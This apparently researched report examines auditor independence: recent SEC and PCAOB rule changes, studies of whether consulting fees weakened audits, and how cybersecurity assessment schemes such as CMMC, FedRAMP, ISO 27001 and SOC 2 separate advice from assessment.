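The SEC loosened Rule 2-01 in October 2020. A company going public in the United States now needs an auditor that met the SEC's independence rules for one past year instead of up to three. The SEC also narrowed which companies count as part of the audit client. An auditor can now more easily consult for a company that has the same owner as its client, such as another business in a private equity fund, unless both companies are material to the owner. The PCAOB then proposed matching changes to its own rules. The comment letters listed in the SEC's *Comments on PCAOB Rulemaking* came from large audit firms, pension funds and a consumer group.

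An earlier PCAOB agenda, in *Standard-Setting, Research, and Rulemaking Projects*, included a project on whether to enhance auditors' ethics and independence obligations. Paul Atkins, the SEC chairman and a longtime critic of the PCAOB, then removed all but one of its five board members, International Accounting Bulletin reported. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). In May 2026 the new board dropped nearly all of the pending projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

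The board has also changed how it enforces its rules. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) lists new restrictions on naming audit clients in settled cases, which could make it harder for investors to learn which companies' audits were affected. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, reported that Logothetis also intended to overhaul the inspection program. Meanwhile, the SEC was hiring for a new enforcement group to pursue violations of auditing standards and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The PCAOB may therefore lose some of its enforcement role to the SEC.

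Hohl, also a former EY partner, is leading the SEC's review of the independence rules. In December 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that the SEC was not working on loosening them. In May 2026 he said that the SEC would consider revising them over the next year, starting with informal guidance. The existing guidance, the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), was last updated in June 2019 and gives only the staff's views. Hohl also said that the PCAOB could revise or rescind its older ethics rules. "They don't need their own rules," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). In June 2026 he denied that the SEC was trying to weaken independence, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*.

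According to Business Report's *The SEC may make audits less complicated*, supporters of the changes say two sets of rules add cost and sometimes contradict each other, and they want companies to have more audit firms to choose from. Hohl is concerned that private equity funds are buying smaller accounting firms and pulling them out of public company audits because of the expense. He also wants to examine alliances between audit firms and technology companies. An auditor may not go into business with an audit client, but it might team up with another company that relies on the client to deliver its service. Hohl said AI partnerships complicate this further.

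The Dig, written by an accountant who once worked on independence compliance at PwC, argues that the same alliances are a reason for strict rules. It points out that the largest audit firms are signing deals to market AI tools from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which will need independent auditors if they go public. The accountant also suspects that the real aim is to let firms sell more tax services to audit clients. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the PCAOB to write standards that protect independence when private equity owns accounting firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*.

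How much protection investors would lose depends on which PCAOB rules are removed. The PCAOB published its November 2026 agenda after what Prickett (2026), in *PCAOB publishes agendas for setting standards and rules following first public consultation*, described as its first public consultation. The agenda contains two separate questions on independence. According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, the first is whether the interim standards are still necessary in their current form, given their overlap with Rule 2-01, and the second is whether changes in auditing call for amending the PCAOB's independence standards and rules more generally. Staff are preparing a proposal for the board to consider in the first quarter of 2027.

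Removing the interim standards alone might do investors little harm. They date largely from the 1980s and 1990s, and some investors and regulators have criticized them as too friendly to the industry. Repealing Rules 3521 to 3525 would matter more. The SEC also bans fees that depend on results, but it exempts some tax matters that the PCAOB's ban covers. The SEC's Rule 2-01 also has no specific equivalent of the PCAOB's bans on aggressive tax schemes and on personal tax work for the client's financial executives. The critics' concern about tax is therefore reasonable, but it can't be judged until the PCAOB publishes its proposal.

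### What the rules leave alone

Under all these rules, the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved formal responsibility for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor from managers to the board's audit committee. But the committee's members are directors of the same company, and they can replace an auditor whose conclusions they dislike.

An accounting firm may also consult for any company it does not audit. It can install accounting systems for one bank while auditing a competitor, and both banks can be important customers. It can also hope to win consulting work from an audit client after another firm takes over the audit. A sector-wide ban, which would bar a firm that audits one company in an industry from consulting for the others, would prevent much of this. The United States has not imposed such a ban on auditors, and the large firms have kept substantial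 consulting businesses.

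## Did limits on consulting make audits better?

Researchers have found little evidence that consulting fees generally made auditors lenient before 2002, and they have struggled to isolate what the ban itself changed. They have found somewhat better evidence that high consulting fees made investors trust a company's accounts less. Most of this research compares companies that bought a lot of consulting from their auditors with companies that bought little. Such comparisons became much easier in 2001, when a new SEC rule began requiring American companies to publish what they paid their auditors for non-audit services.

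### Consulting fees and reported profits

A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in, because the company counts a sale when it delivers the goods, even if the customer pays months later, and has to estimate how many customers will never pay. Accountants call the adjustments that make up this difference accruals, and managers can use them to make a bad year look better. Researchers therefore predict what a company's accruals should be from facts such as its sales growth, and treat the remainder, called discretionary accruals, as a sign of possible manipulation. If a company reports a profit of $50 million but took in $30 million in cash from its operations, its accruals are $20 million. If researchers predicted $12 million, the other $8 million is discretionary.

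*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) applied this measure to the newly published fees. The sample had 3,074 companies, 2,012 of which were in the tests of earnings, according to *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), a review by the Yale law professor Roberta Romano. Companies that spent a larger share of their auditor's fees on non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals. They were also more likely to match analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beat them by a cent, which can mean that managers adjusted the figures to meet the forecasts.

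Higher audit fees, however, were associated with less of both. This is evidence against the simplest version of the self-interest argument, in which an auditor is lenient with any client that pays it a lot. The argument could still hold if consulting was more profitable than auditing, as it often was in the 1990s, or if high audit fees mean that the auditor did more checking.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged the result in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*. They used a similar sample but adjusted the accruals for each company's financial performance. The adjustment matters because a company that is growing fast or doing badly can have unusual accruals for honest reasons, and may also need more advice. After making it, they found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts, and consulting fees were linked only to accruals that reduced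 profit. Companies can also manipulate their accounts by reducing profit now to save it for a later year, but regulators were most worried about inflated profit.

Accruals reveal an auditor's leniency only indirectly, because the client chooses them. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied a decision the auditor makes, which is whether to issue a going-concern opinion. This opinion warns that the client may not survive the next year, and clients dislike it because it can scare off lenders. Of the 1,158 companies in the sample, 96 received this warning for the first time. Companies that paid high non-audit fees were no less likely to receive one. DeFond and colleagues suggested that auditors cared more about avoiding lawsuits and protecting their reputations than about pleasing a client.

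These results can all be true. An auditor might let a client make its profits look better but still warn investors about a likely bankruptcy, because failing to warn them would soon become embarrassing. But the accruals result depends heavily on how researchers model a normal company. Romano lists several attempts to refine Frankel and colleagues' model, and says the original findings did not hold up in any of them. In one, Chung and Kallapur examined 1,871 clients of the Big Five and found no link between accruals and the share of an auditor's revenue that came from the client. When they used Frankel and colleagues' model instead, they found a link only among the smallest companies.

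### How investors reacted

Investors seem to have disliked high consulting fees whether or not the fees affected the audit. Frankel and colleagues found that companies with higher non-audit fees lost share value when they disclosed the fees. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, the researchers called this only "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for a riskier audit. Ashbaugh and colleagues got different results in their own market tests. But Francis and Ke later reported direct evidence that the disclosures made investors think less of the companies.

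*Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?*, a 2006 review of forty years of research, also found mixed evidence. It found no conclusive evidence linking these services to audit failures, but it did find that they could damage the appearance of independence, and that share prices were significantly lower at companies paying their auditors large non-audit fees. The effect on investors is a separate reason for a ban. If investors can't tell a compromised audit from a sound one, they may discount the shares of all companies whose auditors have this conflict, including honest companies whose accounts were unaffected.

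### Restatements and the case against the ban

A restatement is a clearer sign of a bad audit than an unusual accrual, because the company admits that its earlier accounts were wrong. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that had restated their accounts with similar companies that had not. They obtained detailed fees for 1995 to 2000, so they could examine each kind of service separately. Their data covered 432 company-years of fees at restating companies and 512 at the others.

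| What the company paid its auditor for | Link with restatements |
|---|---|
| Services that Congress later banned | None |
| Tax services, which remained legal | Fewer restatements |
| Miscellaneous non-audit services | More restatements |
| The audit itself | More restatements |

These links are tentative, because none of them appeared when Kinney and colleagues compared restating companies with others in matched pairs. Even so, the results don't support Congress's choice of which services to ban. The banned services showed no connection with restatements, while a group of miscellaneous services, some of which may have remained legal, did. Companies with complicated or disorderly accounts cost more to audit and are more likely to get something wrong, so the link with audit fees probably doesn't mean that paying for an audit causes errors. The state of a company's accounts could also explain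 the link with miscellaneous services.

Romano made the broadest case against the ban. Of the 25 studies she collected, 15 found no link between non-audit services and audit quality, and another found no link at the Big Five firms. Three found that the services improved audits. Five found harm, and one more found harm in only one of several versions of its model. Romano concluded that Congress had been "legislating away a nonproblem" and proposed letting companies opt out of the ban. Spence and Prentice questioned her conclusion in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* (2007).

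Romano shows convincingly that Congress acted without much statistical support, but a count of studies can't show that there was no problem. Many of the studies used fees from the same year or two and the same imperfect measure of audit quality, so they could have missed the same problems. Romano herself warned, when discussing similar research on audit committees, that regressions cannot demonstrate causation.

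Some of the studies also suggest the danger was real but limited to certain companies. Larcker and Richardson found no overall link between fees and accruals among 3,424 companies, but did find one in a group with weak boards and other controls, which made up 8.5% of the sample. They also found that clients who mattered more to their auditor's income generally had smaller discretionary accruals. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners* linked these findings to the value auditors place on their reputation. Enron, whose board the Senate investigators criticized for weak oversight, looks more like this weakly governed group than the average company. A rule meant to prevent rare disasters may therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve most audits, though it will impose costs on all of them.

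### What changed after 2002

In *Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?*, Lisic, Myers and colleagues (2019) compared the share of each large accounting firm's total US revenue that came from consulting with how often its audit clients' accounts later turned out to be misstated. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, clients of firms that depended more on consulting had more misstatements. After the Act, they found no significant link and estimated that any remaining effect was small.

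They found the same pattern in the stock market. When a company reports an unexpected profit, its share price should rise less if investors doubt the figures. Before the Act, prices responded less when the company's auditor earned a larger share of its revenue from consulting. That difference was no longer significant after the Act.

This is some of the best evidence for the ban, because the apparent harm faded when firms shifted their consulting from audit clients to other companies. But the law caused only part of that shift. Ernst & Young shed its consulting arm in 2000 and KPMG did so in 2001, before Congress acted, and PwC followed in 2002. The comparison also relies on a few large firms, whose clients make up much of the sample.

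Lisic and colleagues also looked at the services that auditors may still sell to their audit clients. After the Act, clients that bought more advisory and other non-tax services from their auditor had more misstatements, and investors responded less to their reported profits. This may be because the list of banned services is too short, or because troubled companies need more advice. Lisic and colleagues cite research by Beardsley and others that suggests a third possibility. In the mid-2000s, audit offices under pressure to cut audit fees sold more non-audit services to the same clients, and this combination was associated with worse audits.

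The PCAOB's limits on tax services, including its ban on aggressive tax schemes, gave researchers a better test because they were introduced on their own, in 2005 and 2006. Lennox's *Did the PCAOB's restrictions on auditors' tax services improve audit quality?* compared companies that sharply cut the tax services they bought from their auditors with companies that barely changed their purchases. If the limits helped, audit quality should have improved more in the first group. Lennox found no effect on audit quality, as measured by misstatements, tax-related misstatements and going-concern opinions.

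Notbohm and Valencia (2021) reopened the question in *Audit quality effects of the PCAOB's 2006 tax service restrictions* by concentrating on the audits that the limits had affected most. In an earlier conference version, they reported "some evidence" that the limits had worked. That could be true even if an average across all tax work shows no effect, because most tax work is routine and the average could hide the benefit of stopping a few aggressive schemes. In the PCAOB's current review of its independence rules, anyone who wants to keep the tax limits has a plausible argument but only modest data to support it.

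### What auditors learn from consulting

Accounting firms have long argued that consulting makes their audits better. An auditor who has helped a company with its taxes or warehouse systems already knows where the difficult transactions are, and should need less time to find an error. Researchers call this benefit knowledge spillover. Consulting might also improve the accounts directly. In an example Romano cites from Antle and colleagues, an auditor installs an inventory tracking system. If the system works well, the client's figures become more accurate, so the non-audit fee is associated with better accounts.

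In 2000, the Panel on Audit Effectiveness checked whether consulting had affected actual audits. A self-regulatory body of the accounting profession had set up the panel at the SEC chairman's request. The panel's reviewers examined 126 audits by the eight largest firms. In 37 of them, the auditor had also sold the client a service other than tax work. The reviewers found no case in which the service had harmed the audit, and judged that it had helped in about a quarter of those 37. This is useful evidence, but the panel worked before Enron collapsed, and its small sample could have missed a rare failure.

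Choudhary, Koester and Pawlewicz (2013) pointed out that tax is a good place to look for spillover, because the auditor has to check the client's estimate of its own tax bill. That estimate should become more accurate if auditors learn something useful from giving tax advice, and less accurate if the work compromises them. Kinney and colleagues found that companies buying tax services had fewer restatements, which fits the spillover argument and gives some support to Congress's exception for tax work, although companies that plan their taxes carefully may simply be better run.

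The ban stops an auditor from learning about a client by providing the banned services to it. The auditor can still gain general skills by consulting for other companies, and the large firms have been doing far more of this. Consulting brought in an average of 49% of the Big Four's revenue in 2023, compared with 27% for auditing, according to Accounting Today's *Governance and leadership dynamics in accounting firms needs scrutiny*. Regulators worry that people in such firms will start to see themselves as advocates for their clients. An accounting professor and former Big Four auditor told Bloomberg Tax that the culture could deteriorate until large frauds return.

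*The Revival of Large Consulting Practices at the Big 4* (Maksymov, 2020) describes a study of this concern by Maksymov and three colleagues. They identified 63 consulting firms that the Big Four bought between 2007 and 2015, and focused on the audit office in the city where each firm had its headquarters. They then compared how that office's record changed after the purchase with how other offices' records changed over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect every office.

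After an acquisition, severe misstatements became more likely among the office's audit clients if the acquired firm's consulting was unrelated to auditing, and less likely if it was related. The published study, *The revival of large consulting practices at the Big 4* (2020), classed an acquisition as audit-related if it involved enterprise resource planning, the software that companies use to run their accounting, purchasing and inventory together. Auditors have to understand such systems, so nearby specialists could plausibly help them.

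Maksymov and his colleagues also interviewed 17 audit partners and directors. The interviewees said that office leaders sometimes asked audit partners to help the new consultants win projects, which distracted the partners from their audits. They also said that consultants had little incentive to help auditors, so useful knowledge may not reach auditors by itself.

Fedyk, Fedyk and colleagues (2022), in *Do consulting services affect audit quality?*, were more positive about consulting. They used employment profiles covering about 86% of the staff at large US accounting firms to see which skills each office had. The benefit to audits was greatest where the consultants' industry, technical or management skills complemented the auditors' own. It also grew as consultants stayed longer at the firm, and was larger for complex clients. Taken with Maksymov's results, this suggests that a firm can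 gain useful expertise without consulting for the companies it audits. That weakens the claim that a client-by-client ban deprives auditors of knowledge, but it also counts against a sector-wide ban, which could keep the relevant specialists out of the firm entirely.

The ban can also make companies change auditors, since a company that wants to hire a Big Four firm as a consultant may have to stop using it as its auditor. *Client Consulting Opportunities and the Reemergence of Big 4 Consulting Practices* used transcripts of 3,360 companies' calls with investors from 2007 to 2016. According to Colorado State University's *Research sees shift in strategy among Big Four accounting consulting firms*, the researchers found no loss of audit quality among clients that had probably left the Big Four for consulting-related reasons. Cowle, one of the researchers, said the restrictions might inadvertently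 have helped smaller audit firms grow.

### Unconscious bias and disclosure

Psychologists have argued that conflicts of interest can bias even honest auditors. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), by Moore and colleagues, argued that auditors gradually come to favor the answer that suits them, and seldom decide to approve false accounts in return for money. People tend to accept evidence for a conclusion they want and look harder for flaws in evidence against it, usually without noticing. Accounting leaves much room for this bias because many judgments have no single right answer. An auditor who accepts a slightly generous estimate one year will also find it harder to reject a similar one the next year.

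If an auditor's interests can bias him without his knowing it, he can't resist the bias, so the threat of prison or a fine will do little. Removing the interest should work better. But the argument applies to more than consulting, because the wish to keep an audit client can bias an auditor in the same way. It also relies largely on psychological research about judgment in general, which doesn't measure how much the 2002 ban helped.

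A milder remedy is to allow the conflict but require its disclosure, as the SEC partly did in 2000. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look at the jar gave each guesser a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In some sessions, the guessers learned that their adviser would gain from a high guess.

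Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested higher values, and they exaggerated more when they knew that the guessers had been warned. They may have felt that the warning made exaggeration fair, or expected the guessers to discount their advice and raised their suggestions to compensate. The guessers did discount the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them worse off.

Unlike the advisers in the experiment, who risked almost nothing, an auditor can be sued, has a reputation to protect and must follow detailed standards. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that disclosure is harmless. Disclosure would be especially weak protection if readers of a report could not tell how much to discount its findings.

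### Why the effect of the ban is hard to measure

Nobody can observe audit quality directly. Francis and Ke noted that researchers have to infer it from reported earnings, with methods that often fail to detect manipulation. Restatements reveal only the errors that someone finds. Going-concern opinions are rare, so even a large sample may contain too few to show a moderate effect. Suppose half of DeFond and colleagues' 1,158 companies bought little consulting and received 48 of these opinions. If heavy consulting made auditors withhold one in ten from the other half, those companies would receive about 43. Chance could easily produce a gap of five. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* gives the difficulty of measuring audit quality as one possible explanation for the conflict between the market's reaction and the many studies that found no harm. The others are that investors overreacted,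 or that the harm occurred only in a small group of companies. Researchers studying security assessments would have even less evidence, because the theft of a model's weights may never be discovered.

Companies also choose how much consulting to buy. A company going through a merger may need a lot of advice and have unusually difficult accounts, which would make consulting look harmful. A careful board may refuse to buy even permitted services from its auditor, which would have the same effect. But a well-managed company may pay for better systems, which would make consulting look helpful. Researchers can adjust for the differences they can measure, but companies don't publish figures on how cautious their boards are.

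The 2002 law that limited consulting by auditors also created the PCAOB and its inspections, made executives certify their accounts, and required auditors to report on clients' internal controls. Andersen's collapse had also just shown every other firm what a scandal could do to it. If audits improved after 2002, any of these changes could be responsible. The ban also applied to all public companies at once, so researchers have no comparison group of similar American public companies that kept buying the banned services from their auditors.

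Finally, most of these studies measure fees, so they mainly test the self-interest threat. They are poorly suited to detecting a self-review threat, which can be serious even when the fee for the advice is small, as it was for Andersen's advice on the Raptors.

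## How do existing cybersecurity schemes separate advice from assessment?

Several governments and industries rely on outside firms to assess organizations' cybersecurity, and many of those firms also sell advice. The Pentagon makes a firm wait three years before assessing a contractor it helped to prepare. Firms that certify companies against ISO 27001, an international security standard, may not sell anyone advice on meeting it. Accountants who write SOC 2 reports, which technology companies show to their customers, may advise and assess the same client in the same year under certain conditions.

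### The Pentagon's contractors

The US Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check companies that handle sensitive but unclassified military information. At Level 2 of CMMC's three levels, which are unrelated to RAND's, many contractors need a certificate from an outside assessor. The assessor follows a procedure specified in eCFR's *§ 170.11 CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)* to compare the contractor's defenses with a list of government requirements, but does not estimate which attackers the defenses would stop.

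The federal regulation *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, published online in the eCFR, sets the conditions for becoming an assessor. A firm needs approval from a single accreditation body outside the government, and its assessment staff must pass background checks. The Defense Department examines the firm for foreign ownership or influence and assesses the firm's own security to Level 2. Within 27 months of approval, the firm must meet ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) announced a new edition of that standard in April, but in July the regulation still referred to the 2012 edition.

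eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* requires the accreditation body to adopt a code of conduct that restricts consulting. Under the code, nobody may take part in a Level 2 assessment of a company they helped prepare, as a consultant, for any CMMC assessment in the previous three years. The code covers individuals as well as firms, so someone who prepares a contractor in 2026 cannot join another firm and assess the same contractor in 2027.

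The ban applies only to consulting that prepares a company for CMMC. A firm that monitors a contractor's network, or once tested its defenses for an insurer, could argue that this work was not preparation. A broader duty partly fills this gap by requiring everyone in the scheme to avoid actual and perceived conflicts of interest and disclose them in writing. But the regulation leaves the accreditation body to decide when ordinary security work creates such a conflict.

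CMMC bars people from advising and assessing the same contractor, but lets them advise one contractor and assess another. Certified professionals are trained to provide advice and consulting, according to eCFR's *§ 170.13 CMMC Certified Professional (CCP)*, and they may also join assessment teams.

Such a rule works only if investigators can find out who advised whom. Assessors must keep records for six years, including a list of the organizations they consulted for, so an investigator can check the whole look-back period. The accreditation body must investigate possible violations, tell the Pentagon about each new investigation within 72 hours, and report the outcome within 15 business days of finishing. The Pentagon's CMMC office can review the accreditation body's decisions, and it also investigates when someone calls a certificate into question, according to the eCFR.

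The accreditation body's staff and directors face restrictions too. They must disclose their conflicts of interest to the Pentagon and stay out of CMMC work for a year after they leave. The body must also show the Pentagon its plans for raising revenue. These precautions are sensible because the body could otherwise favor the firms whose fees support it.

### FedRAMP and cloud services

FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains that its assessors, formerly called "third-party assessment organizations" (3PAOs), are now called independent assessment services. Assessors need accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), which checks them every year and fully reassesses them at least every two years.

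Under FedRAMP rules that took effect in July 2026, a firm may not assess a cloud service within two years of advising or consulting on it. FedRAMP (2026) calls this restriction "Advisory Separation". FedRAMP can publish exceptions for pilots and other limited processes. If a firm breaks the rule, FedRAMP may call it in for a meeting, demand a plan to correct the problem or revoke its recognition. A firm that loses recognition twice can never get it back.

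FedRAMP's two-year rule is shorter than the Pentagon's three-year one and, more importantly, applies to a particular cloud service instead of the whole company. A firm could advise a provider on its email service and assess the same provider's storage service the next day. The firm would then have two sources of income from one client, and it might end up reviewing its own work if both services use the same system to manage their encryption keys. FedRAMP separately requires that provider demands not influence assessments, but that standard is much harder to enforce than a time limit.

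The rule also discourages an assessor from selling advice after an assessment. Most certified services need a new assessment every year. If the assessor helps redesign a service in March 2027, it cannot assess that service again until March 2029, and the provider will need another firm until then.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) allows assessors to give advice on improving security while they work, unless the advice is likely to compromise the assessment's objectivity. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* gives an example of advice that goes too far: "if you implement it like this then you will pass". So an assessor could point out that one administrator can recover the encryption keys alone, and mention that other companies require two, but it could not promise to approve a particular fix.

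FedRAMP has also reduced what the assessor decides. When a provider applies directly to the program, the assessor reports findings for each security practice but no longer recommends whether to certify the service. Government staff make that decision and expect the assessor to explain its work. Assessors must examine the technical measures, including code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents and screenshots alone. When an agency sponsors a cloud service under the older process, the assessor still usually gives it an overall recommendation.

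A lenient assessor can do less damage when a government reviewer questions its findings. However, the reviewer relies largely on evidence from the provider and the assessor, so the assessor's independence still matters. FedRAMP can assess a system itself, but says this is extremely rare.

### ISO 27001 certifiers

ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security, including how an organization identifies risks, assigns responsibilities and checks that its measures work. Accredited certifiers decide whether a company meets it. They follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers, and ISO/IEC 27006-1, an additional standard for information security.

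The general standard is much stricter than the American schemes. Standards Malaysia's *Conformity assessment* (2017), an identical national edition of the standard, bars a certifier from offering or providing "management system consultancy" to anyone, including customers it does not certify. The ban covers every part of the certifier's legal entity and any organization it controls. A firm therefore has to choose between certifying management systems and advising on them, which is close to a sector-wide ban.

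The ban applies only to consultancy, which means helping to establish, implement or maintain a management system, for example by writing a company's procedures or giving it specific solutions. A certifier may still explain the requirements, teach general courses and point out where a client could improve. It is less clear whether the ban covers purely technical work, such as installing encryption hardware. The hardware may be one of the controls that the management system governs, but installing it is quite different from writing procedures, which the standard gives as an example of consultancy.

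A corporate group can also own both a certifier and a consultancy, as long as the certifier does not control the consultancy. The certifier should normally wait two years after a related consultancy finishes working for a client before certifying that client. This wait is a "recognized mitigation" under the standard. Within the group, the ban therefore applies client by client rather than across the sector. The two businesses may not market their services as linked, and the certifier may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultancy.

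Individual assessors are the other weak point, because certifiers often hire freelancers. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* describes several certifiers that used contracted assessors, most of whom also worked as consultants. After advising a client, an assessor should not take part in certifying it for at least two years. This stops freelancers from reviewing their own advice, but many assessors still prepare other companies for certification.

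The additional standard is stricter about internal audits. A certifier may not provide these for a client whose security management it certifies, and must be independent of any firm or individual that does. A rule like this would have barred Arthur Andersen's "integrated audit" at Enron. European Accreditation's *Question 49.4 ISO/IEC 27006-1 5.2.2 Conflict of interest* (March 2025) confirmed that a freelancer may not do both jobs for the same client, even after the usual two-year wait. The two-year rule still applies to other consulting by freelancers.

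National accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers. The certifiers must also analyze threats to their impartiality, consult people affected by their decisions, and refuse to certify a client when a relationship poses an unacceptable threat. The standard lists all of the accountants' five threats except advocacy, and under it, payment by the client is itself a potential threat.

### SOC 2 reports

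A company that stores other businesses' data often gives them a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm states its opinion of the company's controls over security and sometimes related matters such as privacy. Only licensed accounting firms can issue these reports, according to Mondaq's *SOC 2 Isn't a Software Feature*. The independence rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) apply even though the work is not a financial audit. Mullins explained in *PEEC releases clarifying guidance on independence in SSAE engagements* that the AICPA had revised its code to make this clearer from June 2026, without changing its requirements.

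The code has no general look-back period for advice. Under the version in AICPA (2024), a firm can usually advise a client it also assesses if the client's managers:

- make the significant decisions
- choose someone with suitable skill, knowledge or experience to oversee the work
- evaluate the results and accept responsibility for them.

The firm must agree these terms with the client and document them before it starts work. It may then recommend improvements to the client's controls over business risks and help put them in place, but it must not make the decisions, lead the client's implementation team or take over other management responsibilities. The code also bars some work outright, including designing a client's financial information systems.

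These conditions protect against a firm acting as its client's manager, but they do little about self-review. If a firm recommends a key-recovery procedure and the client's security chief approves it, the client is formally responsible, but the firm's assessors still have to judge their colleagues' advice. The person overseeing the work for the client must understand it but does not need the expertise to do it. When a design is very technical, that person may have little choice but to trust the firm.

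The SEC's rules for auditors of public companies are much stricter, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists services that these auditors may not sell to the companies they audit. For other clients, the profession applies a more flexible test. This is cheaper for small companies, which may struggle to find two suitable firms, but it relies heavily on assessors to judge their own conflicts of interest.

SOC 2 has a newer problem that a ban on consulting by assessors would not solve. Many companies now prepare for their SOC 2 reports with software that helps them design, run and monitor their controls. The software vendor may recommend an assessor, or sell the assessment and the software as one package. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warned that an assessor's independence may be impaired if a vendor effectively controls its fee. It also described contracts that let a vendor observe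 the assessor's work, impose deadlines, or stop the assessor from criticizing the vendor.

In such an arrangement, the assessor doesn't sell advice to the client, but it may depend on the vendor for most of its new clients, and the vendor wants those clients to pass quickly. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of "Fast and Easy" Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026) added that assessors' independence could come into question if they accept unrealistic deadlines or if the vendor promises its clients good results. An independence rule would need to cover these referrals as well as direct consulting fees.

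The AICPA oversees quality mainly through peer review, in which accountants examine another firm's work. Its Peer Review Board has been monitoring firms that use vendors' software to produce large numbers of SOC 2 reports, according to the *Journal of Accountancy* article "AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks." State accountancy boards, which license the firms, can act on complaints that a firm has ignored professional standards.

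### Payment cards

Companies that handle payment cards have to follow a security standard called PCI DSS. The card brands set up the PCI Security Standards Council to manage it. Large merchants and payment processors commonly hire a Qualified Security Assessor, a firm the council has approved to check compliance. The council also qualifies the individual employees who do the work.

The council's qualification requirements let these firms sell security products and services to the companies they assess. A firm must keep assessment duties separate so that the people doing an assessment have no conflict of interest. It must disclose in its report when the client uses security products that the firm made or manages. If it recommends its own product as a fix, it must also mention alternatives on the market. It may not assess a company that it owns or that owns it. The council reviews assessors'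 reports and can put a firm on probation or remove it from the approved list.

Recommending alternatives gives the client a fairer choice of products but doesn't help much with self-review, because the firm may still judge a product it sold. Disclosure is also weaker than it appears, since the full report normally goes to banks and card companies, and cardholders never see it. The coin-jar experiment by Cain and colleagues is another reason to doubt that disclosure is enough.

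### Simulated attacks on banks

The Bank of England's CBEST program, which began in 2014, tests banks' security by simulating attacks on them. One team of specialists studies who might target a bank and how. Another then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems, without most of its staff knowing. The bank hires the firms that do this work, and CREST, an industry body, accredits them. The bank's regulators follow the test closely and agree with the bank on a plan for fixing the weaknesses. CBEST relies mainly on this accreditation and supervision to keep testers honest.

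The European Central Bank and national central banks created the European Union's counterpart, TIBER-EU, in 2018. They updated it in 2025 to match the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires the more important financial firms to undergo such tests. Under the EU's technical standards for that law, people working on a test may not defend the client at the same time, or do other work for it that could create a conflict of interest. One company may supply both the research on attackers and the simulated attack, but it must use separate teams for them.

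These limits apply to the people working on the test while it lasts, so they appear to leave room for a firm to sell the bank defensive work afterward, or through other staff. The exercise also includes some advice, because the attackers and the bank's defenders review the attack together after it ends.

Strict separation of advice from assessment is less necessary in these supervised attack tests, because the result is partly a demonstration. If the testers reach the payment system, the bank can hardly deny it. A biased firm could still attack halfheartedly and report that the defenses held, but the authority's staff make that harder by approving the attack scenarios and watching the progress. At the end, the authority attests only that the test followed the rules, so the bank can't buy a certificate of good security by hiring a friendlier tester.

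### Waiting periods, total bans and conditions

| Scheme | Who may assess | Limit on advising | Who is bound | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 2 | Firms approved by the accreditation body | Three-year wait after preparing the client for any CMMC assessment | Firms and individuals | Accreditation body and Pentagon |
| FedRAMP | Firms with A2LA accreditation and FedRAMP recognition | Two-year wait after advising on the same cloud service | Firms | FedRAMP and A2LA |
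| ISO 27001 | Accredited certifiers | No management-system consulting for anyone; usually a two-year wait if a related firm or individual assessor advised the client | Certifiers, organizations they control, and individuals | National accreditation bodies |
| SOC 2 | Licensed accounting firms | Most advice allowed if the client's managers decide and take responsibility | Firms and individual accountants | Peer reviewers and state boards |
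| Payment cards | Firms and employees qualified by the council | Allowed with separate duties and disclosure | Firms and their assessment staff | PCI Security Standards Council |
| CBEST | Accredited testing firms | Relies on accreditation and supervision | Testing firms | Accreditation body and regulators |
| TIBER-EU | Testers that meet EU requirements | No conflicting work for the client during the test | Staff on the test | Central banks or other test authorities |

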